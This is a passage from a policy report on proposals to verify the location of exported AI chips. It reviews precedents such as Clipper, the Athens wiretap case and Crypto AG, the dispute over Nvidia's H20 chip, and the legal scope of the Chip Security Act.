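- the session key, which the sending chip had encrypted with its own permanent unit key
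- a short checksum, which let the receiving chip test whether the block was valid

Two federal agencies each held half of every unit key. To listen to a call, police would intercept it along with the block, read the serial number and present their legal authorisation to both agencies to get the two halves. Police could then combine the halves, recover the session key and decrypt the call.

Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, examined prototype cards from the NSA that used the same system and found that users could use the encryption without leaving a key for the government. A sender could produce a block that passed the receiving chip's test but contained no usable session key. This took about 42 minutes on average with one prototype card, which was too slow for a phone call but tolerable for e-mail or stored files. Sixty cards would have cut the wait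 to under 45 seconds.

The flaw therefore let users avoid key escrow but did not let outsiders read their messages. Blaze wrote that none of his methods would "permit an attacker to discover the contents of encrypted traffic", and that in some sense they made users safer by removing the access field as a possible target. NIST, the government's standards institute, quoted him on this point in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (2 June 1994). It also argued that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would choose an easier method, such as a second layer of encryption.

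Critics of chip tracking describe the flaw differently. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy writes that it "allowed unauthorized access through this very backdoor", which suggests that intruders could listen in. Nvidia writes more vaguely of flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. Both descriptions imply that users were the victims, when the flaw actually harmed the police.

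The history of key escrow still gives critics some support. Blaze considers key escrow unworkable whatever its details, partly because a growing database of users' keys would have been a very attractive target. His 1994 paper also shows that stricter enforcement can create new weaknesses. To stop users from sending false blocks, a device could have been designed to destroy itself after too many invalid ones. But an adversary could then have destroyed an innocent person's device by sending noise down the line. A chip that shut down whenever it detected tampering or missed a location check could pose the same problem.

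Clipper also failed commercially. AT&T was the only company to make a full product with it, and customers had little reason to buy special hardware when software could encrypt data cheaply. Officials tried to revive key escrow as "key recovery", but gave up by the end of the decade and relaxed the export rules. The government had already abandoned the chip by the time the NSA declassified its cipher in 1998.

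The comparison between Clipper and chip monitoring is weakest for location checks, because the key that signs a location reply can't decrypt anything, while police could use Clipper's escrowed keys to read private conversations. Monitoring would be much more like Clipper if the verifier held keys that could decrypt a customer's protected work. Blaze's finding is more of a warning to regulators, because he showed that people who possess a device may find a way to keep its benefits while avoiding supervision.

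### When intruders used systems built for police

Criminals or spies have turned official surveillance systems against the people who relied on them. In Greece, unknown intruders used one such system to tap about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network between August 2004 and March 2005. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the American embassy.

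Prevelakis and Spinellis, in *The Athens Affair*, reconstructed the case from parliamentary testimony and technical records. The intruders used a wiretapping function that Ericsson had built into its telephone switches for lawful use by police. Vodafone had never bought the lawful-interception option, but an upgrade in early 2003 had included the part that copied calls. Vodafone did not have the companion program that staff would normally use to order and record each tap, so an auditor had no such records to compare with the taps actually running. The intruders installed their own software to operate the dormant function, and nobody noticed until text messages began to fail in January 2005. Vodafone removed the software in March, and the Greek communications-privacy authority later fined the company €76 million.

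Spinellis notes that both Blaze and the security researcher Steven Bellovin concluded that interception functions attract abuse, and that Bellovin also stressed logging and proper procedures. In the Greek case, the function was present but not in use, which is the most relevant detail for AI chips. CNAS has argued that building governance features into chips early would let governments activate them quickly in an emergency. But the Greek case shows that an intruder may activate such a feature first, and that an owner who does not use it may not be watching it. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware monitoring could be used to surveil people who use AI hardware for legitimate purposes.

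How closely a dormant chip function resembles the Ericsson case depends on what the function can do. Ericsson's function copied conversations, so the intruders who misused it obtained those conversations. A dormant function that copied a chip's data or restricted its operation would carry a comparable risk, while a dormant location check would give an intruder much less.

Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into American telephone companies, better illustrates the danger of a breached database. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, said that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. A foreign intelligence service could use such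 information to learn which of its agents were under investigation. A chip-monitoring agency might hold similarly sensitive records, such as a list of the data centres it suspected of smuggling.

The case does not prove that surveillance functions caused the intrusions. Fortune (2024) reported that officials first suspected the hackers wanted access to foreign-intelligence surveillance, but by December 2024 thought the aim was broader access to the telephone networks. The networks were also generally weak. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the government was warned four years before the article's publication that their condition was "perilous". The hackers might well have broken in even if no law had required the companies to support wiretaps, but the wiretap records gave them more to take.

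The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the law requiring carriers to support wiretaps also requires them to secure their networks against unlawful interception, according to EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025). The commission reconsidered that ruling in a November 2025 order, over one commissioner's dissent. In March 2026, the FBI was investigating suspicious activity linked to one of its own systems, which it uses to manage wiretaps and surveillance warrants. It was not clear whether Salt Typhoon was involved, according to Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*.

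### What independent tests found about attestation

Attestation is only as reliable as the hardware that protects its keys. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack on the trusted execution environments of the latest Intel and AMD server processors. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that they extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. They could then sign false statements that a program was running inside a protected environment. On AMD's processors, they extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine.

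The researchers also tested Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which is meant to protect work on a GPU from the machine's operator. They presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own and passed the check while running their work without any protection. The attack required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, although earlier work had estimated that such an attack would cost about $170,000.

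Intel and AMD published advisories, according to SecurityWeek. But the companies regard attacks of this kind as out of scope, so they don't guarantee that their products will withstand them, and customers must trust whoever runs the machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors. Two similar attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

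These results matter less to an owner worried about outside attackers, because someone who can open a server inside a guarded data centre already has many ways to do harm. They matter more for export enforcement, where the likely attacker is the chip's own user, a case that Intel and AMD exclude. Cloud customers also have reason for concern, because a dishonest operator could claim protections that it had switched off.

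The researchers got past the Nvidia GPU check by exploiting its dependence on the main processor, and they do not report extracting a key from the GPU. If the GPU itself signs every location reply, a smuggler could not use this result alone to make a particular GPU appear somewhere else. Reports on computation would be easier to falsify if they relied on the main processor to confirm what had run.

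Some operators have responded to the attack by adding location checks of their own. Chuang and colleagues describe services that now check that a machine is in a trusted cloud facility, or that its processor is on an approved list, before giving it secrets. These checks serve the customer, who wants to know that no attacker can open the server.

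## Is there evidence of covert surveillance through AI chips?

The most prominent claim that AI chips already contain hidden controls came from China's internet regulator in July 2025 and concerned Nvidia's H20. The regulator cited American politicians and experts, but its statement described no test of a chip. To provide evidence of covert surveillance, someone would need to find a function that Nvidia had not disclosed or show that a chip had sent out data without its owner's knowledge. Showing that a chip could report its location would not be enough. American authorities have secretly tracked AI servers, but they used separate devices hidden in the shipments.

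### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market after Washington tightened its export rules in late 2023. The Trump administration blocked sales in April 2025 and reversed its decision in July. Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May to require location checks on exported chips, and in July the administration's AI Action Plan proposed exploring "new and existing location verification features". On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors, which are hidden ways around the owner's protections, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese chips.

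The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the CAC said that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were "already mature". It told Nvidia to explain the "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20 and to submit supporting material.

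English versions of the statement differ in how clearly they say that the chips already had tracking and shutdown functions. The state broadcaster CGTN's report, *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025), says that the technologies "have matured", which could mean only that Nvidia was able to build them. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a version that says the chips "have location tracking" and a remote shutdown, which would mean that the functions were already there. Neither version says that anyone had used them against a Chinese customer.

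The CAC did not name its experts. CGTN mentioned Representative Bill Foster. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025), Foster said that chip-tracking technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent technical experts agreed.

That article was probably the CAC's source, but it supports only half of the allegation. Foster also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but he described this as harder than checking their location. He said lawmakers could now ask chipmakers how they would do it, which suggests the technology was far from mature.

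Nvidia denied the allegation the same day. A spokesperson said its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Fortune, 2025). The company published its general case against kill switches a few days later. However, Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake, and outsiders can't confirm its denial without examining the chip and its firmware.

Chinese commentators initially treated the backdoor as unproven. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, discussed what would follow "if Nvidia's chips really have backdoor risks", according to CTILS's *Experts* (2025). The *People's Daily* then demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia. This put the burden of proof on the company, although it is much harder to prove that a chip has no hidden function than to demonstrate one that has been found.

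On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further and claimed that Nvidia's chips could be shut down remotely through a hardware backdoor, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). Tech Edition (2025) reports that the account cited the bill introduced in May and an American surveillance initiative from 1992, apparently the Clipper chip. These are evidence of what some American officials have wanted, but they don't show that the H20 contains a backdoor.

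Later events confirmed part of what the CAC had said about capability. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated the optional location software that became Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips and was still exploring how to support the older Hopper generation, which includes the H20. The software shows that Nvidia could locate chips with their owners' cooperation, which is different from the H20 having a hidden function.

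In 2026, the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 export-controlled Nvidia B300 chips in the network of the state-owned China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava found them through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-centre operators install to monitor their own machines and that can often be reached from outside the data centre, sometimes without a password. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. China Telecom probably did not intend to reveal the chips, but they were detected through exposed monitoring software, not a secret transmitter. The case shows that ordinary telemetry can reveal a chip's presence without a backdoor.

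### What happened to Chinese purchases

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs puts the likely fines at no more than 500,000 yuan for a company. A formal cybersecurity review would have been a much greater threat. In 2023, the CAC took less than two months to announce that the American memory-chip maker Micron had failed such a review. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

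Chinese authorities discouraged H20 purchases without announcing a review. By 12 August 2025, they had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging use of the chip, most strongly for government or national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, said that month that it had enough GPUs and no plans to buy H20s, according to a summary in ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). In November 2025, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that H20 sales in the latest quarter had been only about $50 million. She said large orders had not come, and blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China.

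The security allegation probably contributed to the weak sales, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Chinese buyers had heard American officials describe the H20 as an outdated "fourth-generation" chip, and Beijing wanted them to support domestic suppliers. Tencent cited more efficient software and Chinese accelerators, not backdoors. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics saw the summons partly as bargaining. She said in The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips* that Nvidia's chips had become "dispensable for China" and that China could easily use them in negotiations. The timing does not show that the security concern was invented, because a government can sincerely hold such a concern and also find it useful in a trade dispute.

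### Trackers hidden in server shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that the US government had secretly been tracking some AI hardware. The article, republished by Maritime Professional as *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025), cites two people with direct knowledge of the practice, who said US authorities had placed location trackers in selected shipments that the authorities thought smugglers might divert to China. Five other people in the server supply chain knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro.

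The trackers were usually in the packaging, but a 2024 shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones hidden in the packaging, and others inside the servers. Some of the larger devices were about the size of a smartphone. The sources said the Commerce Department's export enforcement agency was typically involved, and that Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI might also take part. Reuters could not establish how often the authorities used trackers or when they began using them for AI chips. Dell said it knew of no such government initiative, and Super Micro declined to comment.

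American investigators have hidden trackers in shipments of export-controlled goods for decades. In 1985, customs officers with a search warrant intercepted a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. One of Reuters' sources said that agents today sometimes get a warrant and sometimes only administrative approval. They may tell a company that is not under investigation about the tracker, or install it without the company's knowledge.

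This is good evidence of covert tracking, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. It is not evidence about the chips themselves, because a hidden tracker is a separate device that reports its own position. The tracker works independently of the GPU, so it can follow a crate while the servers are switched off. A location function in a chip would work only while the chip had power and a connection, but it would be present in every unit sold and could keep working for as long as the owner used the chip. Depending on its design, it could also have access to information about the chip's workload that a tracker in a box does not have.

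An owner can also find a tracker and throw it away. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers. An affidavit in an American criminal case from August 2025 quotes one alleged conspirator telling another to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing Nvidia chips. Removing a function from a chip's circuits or signed firmware would be far harder, so buyers might reasonably worry more about a function built in this way.

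The trackers inside servers are still relevant to those worries because whoever put them there had access to the hardware before it reached the customer. Someone with that access could in principle install something more intrusive.

### Crypto AG and the NSA's interception of hardware

Intelligence agencies have used both a trusted manufacturer and a delivery route to access other governments' communications. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, based on internal histories from both agencies, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought it in 1970. The agencies had the company sell machines with weakened encryption, which let them read messages that customers thought were secure.

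Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The Germans gave up their share in the early 1990s, but the CIA remained an owner until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry concluded in November 2020 that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company.

Most of the company's employees did not know. Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months, although he did not know who owned the company. His case does not show that Nvidia's denial is false, but it is a reason to be cautious about any company's denial, since a spokesperson can sincerely deny something that only a few colleagues know about.

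In the second precedent, the National Security Agency (NSA) tampered with equipment without needing the manufacturer's help. An internal NSA document from June 2010 describes how staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to surveillance targets. They took the equipment to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" in it, repackaged it and sent it on. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the document in 2014 from the files that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. An accompanying photograph shows staff opening a box with the logo of Cisco, the American network-equipment maker.

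In one operation, an implant in equipment bound for Syria's state telecommunications company connected to the NSA several months later and gave the agency access to the network. The document does not show that Cisco knew about the interceptions. Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, complained about them in a letter to President Obama.

Both cases show that American intelligence had a strong motive to gain access through equipment that foreign governments trusted. An agency could use the same methods with AI chips, either seeking access through the manufacturer, as with Crypto AG, or tampering with servers in transit. Since AI chips process valuable and sometimes secret work, it would be surprising if no intelligence agency had considered either method.

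Neither case shows that an agency has done this to an AI chip. Crypto AG's machines were easier to exploit in one respect, because their owners transmitted the encrypted messages themselves and the agencies only had to intercept and decrypt them. A hidden function in a data-centre GPU would have to send data out through the owner's network, where someone might notice the traffic. The NSA's implants had the same problem, but the agency put them in selected shipments. A backdoor in every H20 would give Chinese engineers a large number of chips to search, and its discovery could destroy Nvidia's business in many countries.

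Neither operation needed disclosed monitoring, so rejecting a location requirement would not protect buyers from tampering. But a monitoring service could make tampering harder to notice, because an owner who already expects its servers to contact Nvidia every minute may overlook a little extra traffic to the same address.

### How suspicion affects foreign buyers

Fear of a backdoor may reduce American companies' sales even if no backdoor exists, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS expects buyers to see chips with built-in enforcement features as instruments of American regulation. Suppliers elsewhere, particularly in Europe and Israel, could then win customers by presenting their products as neutral, even without better technology. Beijing could cite even a limited tracking requirement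 as proof that China and non-aligned countries need their own chips.

CSIS compares this with the F-35 fighter jet. It reports that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or abandoned purchases, partly because of American control through the aircraft's software. The comparison supports the claim that close partners care about such control, though CSIS also gives rising costs and a desire for strategic autonomy as reasons. Governments that reject the F-35 can buy other modern fighters, but CSIS names no European or Israeli chip that could replace Nvidia's best products.

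Its other main example is the H20 dispute, which began before any law required tracking. Suspicion in that case arose from proposals and public remarks, so it might persist even if Congress dropped the requirement. China is also an unusual customer because it is the main target of the export controls and already wanted to replace American chips. Its reaction is weak evidence of what a buyer in France or Malaysia would do.

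Evidence from Asia in 2026 mostly shows that buyers still depend on Nvidia. Chinese companies kept renting its chips in overseas data centres after their government's warnings about the H20. When Washington restricted this in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. James Chai of the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore told CNA that Chinese AI companies were "still heavily dependent" on Nvidia's most advanced chips. This weakens Zhang's view that China could do without Nvidia's chips, although she was speaking about the less powerful ones that the company could then sell there.

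We can no longer tell from Chinese sales figures whether buyers would reject Nvidia's chips over security. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China, including the H200, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. Alibaba has developed its own chip, the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China. Even without fears of surveillance, Alibaba had a strong reason to do this, since Washington could cut off its supply at any time.

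Before Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States, it reportedly made enrolment in Fleet Intelligence a condition for becoming an official partner in Southeast Asia. Partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware, so cloud companies in the region can refuse to enrol only by giving up that advantage. Singh reports in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* that sellers have since told neoclouds to exclude Chinese customers altogether if they want to keep buying. Suppliers can make such demands only when buyers have few good alternatives. A company that accepts them may still resent them and look for another supplier when one becomes available.

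Buyers in the Gulf have also accepted conditions. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened in Germany in September 2025 with European Union funding, uses about 24,000 Nvidia chips despite the project's interest in technological independence. Both examples predate the Fleet Intelligence requirement, so they are not evidence of how customers will react to compulsory monitoring.

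Some reply to CSIS that buyers have few substitutes, and the evidence so far supports them. But CSIS's prediction is mainly about the longer term, so today's shortage does not refute it. Designing a competitive chip takes years, and governments that distrust Nvidia may fund that work long before they can stop buying its products.

Supporters of monitoring also argue that an open design could increase trust. TRT World reports that security specialists think companies can build location verification without compromising the chip or its customers' confidentiality. CSIS recommends voluntary verification, which would give companies easier access to American technology if they show how they use their chips. An honest cloud company in Malaysia, for example, might welcome a way to prove that it had not sent its chips to China.

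Such a company would also want to know exactly what the chip reports. If Nvidia published the code and the format of every message, customers could check the messages against the traffic leaving their own networks. This would address many concerns about the disclosed function, but it would not give the *People's Daily* the proof it demanded, because a chip with a fully documented location check could still contain undisclosed functions.

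## What would the Chip Security Act require, and where are its legal limits?

The Chip Security Act would require the US Commerce Department to ensure that someone can check whether exported AI chips are illegally in China or another restricted country. The June 2026 text also allows inspections and assurances from trusted companies, so the chips would not necessarily have to report their own location. This version is less intrusive than the 2025 original, but much would depend on rules the department has yet to write. Existing law would restrain the department only weakly, especially when a chip's owner is foreign.

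### How the bill reached the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) proposed the same requirement in the House. The U.S. House of Representatives posted a looser draft that also allowed on-site audits and company certifications, and a draft dated 29 August 2025 extended the deadline to a year.

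The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to none according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The bill had gained urgency a week earlier, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The revised text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require each exported chip to have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". The mechanism need not involve a location signal.

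On 28 June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding the Chip Security Act to the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2027. His text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), shows that the sponsors had moved far from the original bill. According to MeriTalk, the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's bill remained stalled.

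*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scandal involving Nvidia strengthened support for tighter export controls in November. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. Her sources said that the bill had undergone "minimal changes", but she does not report which earlier text they meant. As of 4 December 2026, negotiators had not released the final text and Congress had not passed it.

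The bill's chances looked good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. But Nvidia, with White House support, had led a lobbying effort that removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the previous year's defence package. That act would have given American buyers priority for AI chips. If Congress does not pass the Chip Security Act before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

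### What changed between the versions

| Subject | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Chips and computers in listed export-control categories | Similar categories, but only products for data centres; excludes CPUs and most network-switch chips |
| Permitted methods | Location verification on every chip | On-site audits, company attestations, delay-based location checks or other methods that Commerce accepts |
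| Main deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Reporting problems | Licence holders must report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Commerce may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a "destination of concern" |
| Central record | Commerce may record each chip's location and user | The same, but many more companies may have to supply information |
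| Confidentiality | Commerce must "prioritize confidentiality" in later mechanisms | Commerce must prioritise reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks in later mechanisms; existing export-control secrecy rules apply |
| Further study | Includes checks on a chip's workload and ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Names neither, but allows study of any method of preventing unauthorised use |
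| Kill switches and geofencing | No clause | Does not direct Commerce to require them |

The May 2025 bill had no exception for consumer products, so it could have covered powerful gaming cards such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which the US government had brought under the same controls in 2023. The June text is also narrower than some supporters suggest, because most chips would fall outside the Act and even a covered chip might need only an audit. Senator Elizabeth Warren, for example, said in December that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged", according to Eastland.

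The June text also requires less precise location information. Under the May bill, a licence holder would have had to report a chip that moved from the approved data centre in Malaysia to another nearby. The June requirement covers only diversion to a destination of concern, meaning a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary of Commerce adds. A coarse location check can often show whether a chip is in such a country. However, Commerce would keep its power to record each chip's location and current user, and the text doesn't limit the location record to the country a chip is in or set a date for deleting the record.

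The May bill required a report only when someone had credible information that something was wrong, while the June text would let Commerce require one when a mechanism failed to confirm that nothing was wrong. Suppose a data centre in Indonesia loses its network connection and 500 chips miss a location check. Even with no evidence of smuggling, the company might have to report all 500 unless it fixed the problem within whatever "reasonable time" Commerce allowed. A rule this broad would catch more smugglers, who could otherwise avoid a report by disconnecting their chips, but it would also put more honest owners under suspicion.

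Foreign owners would probably be monitored more than American ones. An American company could attest that its own chips were all accounted for if it could show that it continuously controlled their operation, repair and disposal, and it might then need no location signal. Commerce could also accept attestations from other companies it considers reliable, but a new cloud company in Malaysia might struggle to qualify. The June text explicitly lets Commerce vary the requirements by region and by company.

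The deadlines are long. If the Act became law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and complete them by the end of the year. It would then have until the end of 2028 to assess possible improvements, and up to two more years to require them. Rehman, who has no legal training, criticises this timetable as too slow and points out that the audits need only be "periodic". An owner who knew when inspectors were coming could take chips away or bring them back beforehand. Commerce could prevent this by requiring unannounced visits, which the Act permits but doesn't mention.

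### Does the Act ban kill switches?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause it cites does not go that far. In the June text, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's capability or function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would restrict a chip when it was outside an approved area.)

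The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches means only that the Act cannot be read as obliging Commerce to require one. Commerce might still choose to do so, whereas a ban would say that the Secretary "shall not require" a kill switch. The same introductory words apply to the clauses on physical changes to hardware and on mechanisms that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, so those clauses are not bans either.

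The Commerce Department would still need a legal basis for requiring a kill switch. The Act's main requirement is a poor basis because it covers mechanisms that verify whether a chip has been diverted, which a kill switch does not do. The power to require "enhancements" is a better basis, since Commerce must examine ways to stop people from tampering with chips and may examine any other method of preventing their "unauthorized use". Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers, so officials could also try to make a kill switch a condition of an export licence. A court might find that either approach exceeded the department's authority, but the clause that supporters cite would not settle the case.

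Supporters are right that the bill has moved away from kill switches. The May 2025 version required a study of how to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The June text drops that study and the instruction to look for mechanisms that would serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate.

### Cost, foreign reach and discretion

Neither version estimates the cost or specifies who would pay. Under the June text, Congress would create the duty first and receive the department's cost analysis up to 210 days later. Chip designers and exporters would pay at first, and probably pass much of the cost on to customers. Companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, would be exempt. Breaches would count as violations of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main American export-control statute, which allows up to 20 years in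 prison for wilful offences.

Foreign chipmakers outside American jurisdiction would not have these costs, so the June text lets the Secretary waive requirements. The Secretary could do this only after finding that the mechanisms placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export-control powers had not dealt adequately with the foreign competition. Congress would also have to receive a detailed quantitative analysis 30 days before the waiver. An exporter or chip owner would have no right to a waiver, however large its costs.

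The objection about extraterritorial reach is partly an objection to American export controls in general, which follow a product after it leaves the country. The Act would apply to re-exports from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a single country. If one cloud company in Kuala Lumpur sold its Nvidia servers to another, American law could require a security mechanism for the chips even though the sale crossed no border. The main requirement would not cover a chip already abroad that stayed with its existing owner. Commerce could still include that chip in its central record, because the record covers any product that "has been exported".

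To build the record, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export. Under the May bill, only people who held a licence or other authorisation would have had to provide it. The change would help investigators follow a chip through several resellers, but it would also apply to companies that have never dealt with the department, such as a local firm that guards a data centre.

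The strongest objection is to how much discretion the department would have. The Secretary would choose the acceptable mechanisms, decide which countries are destinations of concern and determine which new products are "substantially similar" to those already covered. The Secretary could also verify a chip's ownership and location "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate". Some flexibility makes sense because chips change quickly, and a law that prescribed one method might soon be obsolete. The June text also requires public consultation and advice from privacy and security experts. But officials would only have to listen, and an owner cannot tell from the Act what data a chip will have to provide.

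### Is the technology feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association says tracking mandates are "potentially infeasible," but according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia had privately called the bill's requirements technically doable. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

Neither statement is strong evidence. The association was arguing against a rule that would burden its members, and it hedged its claim with "potentially". Foster is a sponsor of the bill and was describing a private conversation with no written record. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. It is requiring neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, and Eastland reports that it promoted the software as a "new piece of technology" after Huang's Senate hearing. Nvidia would be unlikely to require the software if it thought locating chips was impossible.

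This supports Foster's account for recent chips whose owners cooperate, but it does not show that Nvidia could reliably locate a chip whose owner was trying to deceive it. Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, while the Act would also cover older exports. TEE.fail also shows that people with physical access to a server can forge some attestations. The association could therefore be right about a check that must withstand determined smugglers, even if Foster is right that Nvidia can build a simpler one.

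The dispute matters less under the June text than under the May 2025 bill, because Commerce could use audits or attestations if location checks proved too unreliable. Both versions also limit the initial requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. An exporter could cite those words against a demand for untested technology, but Commerce would be the first to judge what was feasible, and an exporter that disagreed would struggle to challenge that judgement in court.

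### What export-control law already permits

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department attach conditions to licences, require compliance measures and demand information from American and foreign companies. The department has already made the Gulf chip sales of November 2025 conditional on security and reporting requirements. If Congress rejected the Chip Security Act, the department could still try to require location checks for individual licences. The new Act would oblige it to require these checks, including for exports that need no individual licence.

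The 2018 law contains some restraints. It states a policy of using export controls only to the extent necessary, but such a general statement gives a company little to enforce. Section 1761(h) is more useful to companies, and the June text would apply it to chip monitoring. It requires Commerce to withhold information that companies submit from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest, so a competitor could not normally get a cloud company's chip records through a freedom-of-information request. Other federal agencies could still get the records, because officials must share information relevant to enforcement.

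The June text would also apply section 1762, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Companies normally use that law to ask courts to strike down rules that are arbitrary or were adopted without proper consultation. In 2022, a federal appeals court held that the exemption barred Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, from suing under the Administrative Procedure Act over its place on the Entity List. The court also held that the company's claim that Commerce had exceeded its powers would probably fail.

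An exporter that objected to a chip-monitoring rule would be in a similar position. It could still argue that the rule was unconstitutional or clearly beyond the department's authority, but it would have trouble arguing that the rule was merely unreasonable. Consultation under the June text therefore offers less protection than it appears to, because a company could not easily go to court if officials ignored the feedback they received.

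### Would hacking law protect an owner?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The law can cover foreign computers that affect American commerce. Anyone who suffers qualifying damage or loss can sue, usually if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. A cloud company in Singapore could in principle use the law against a hacker who broke into its servers through a location function.

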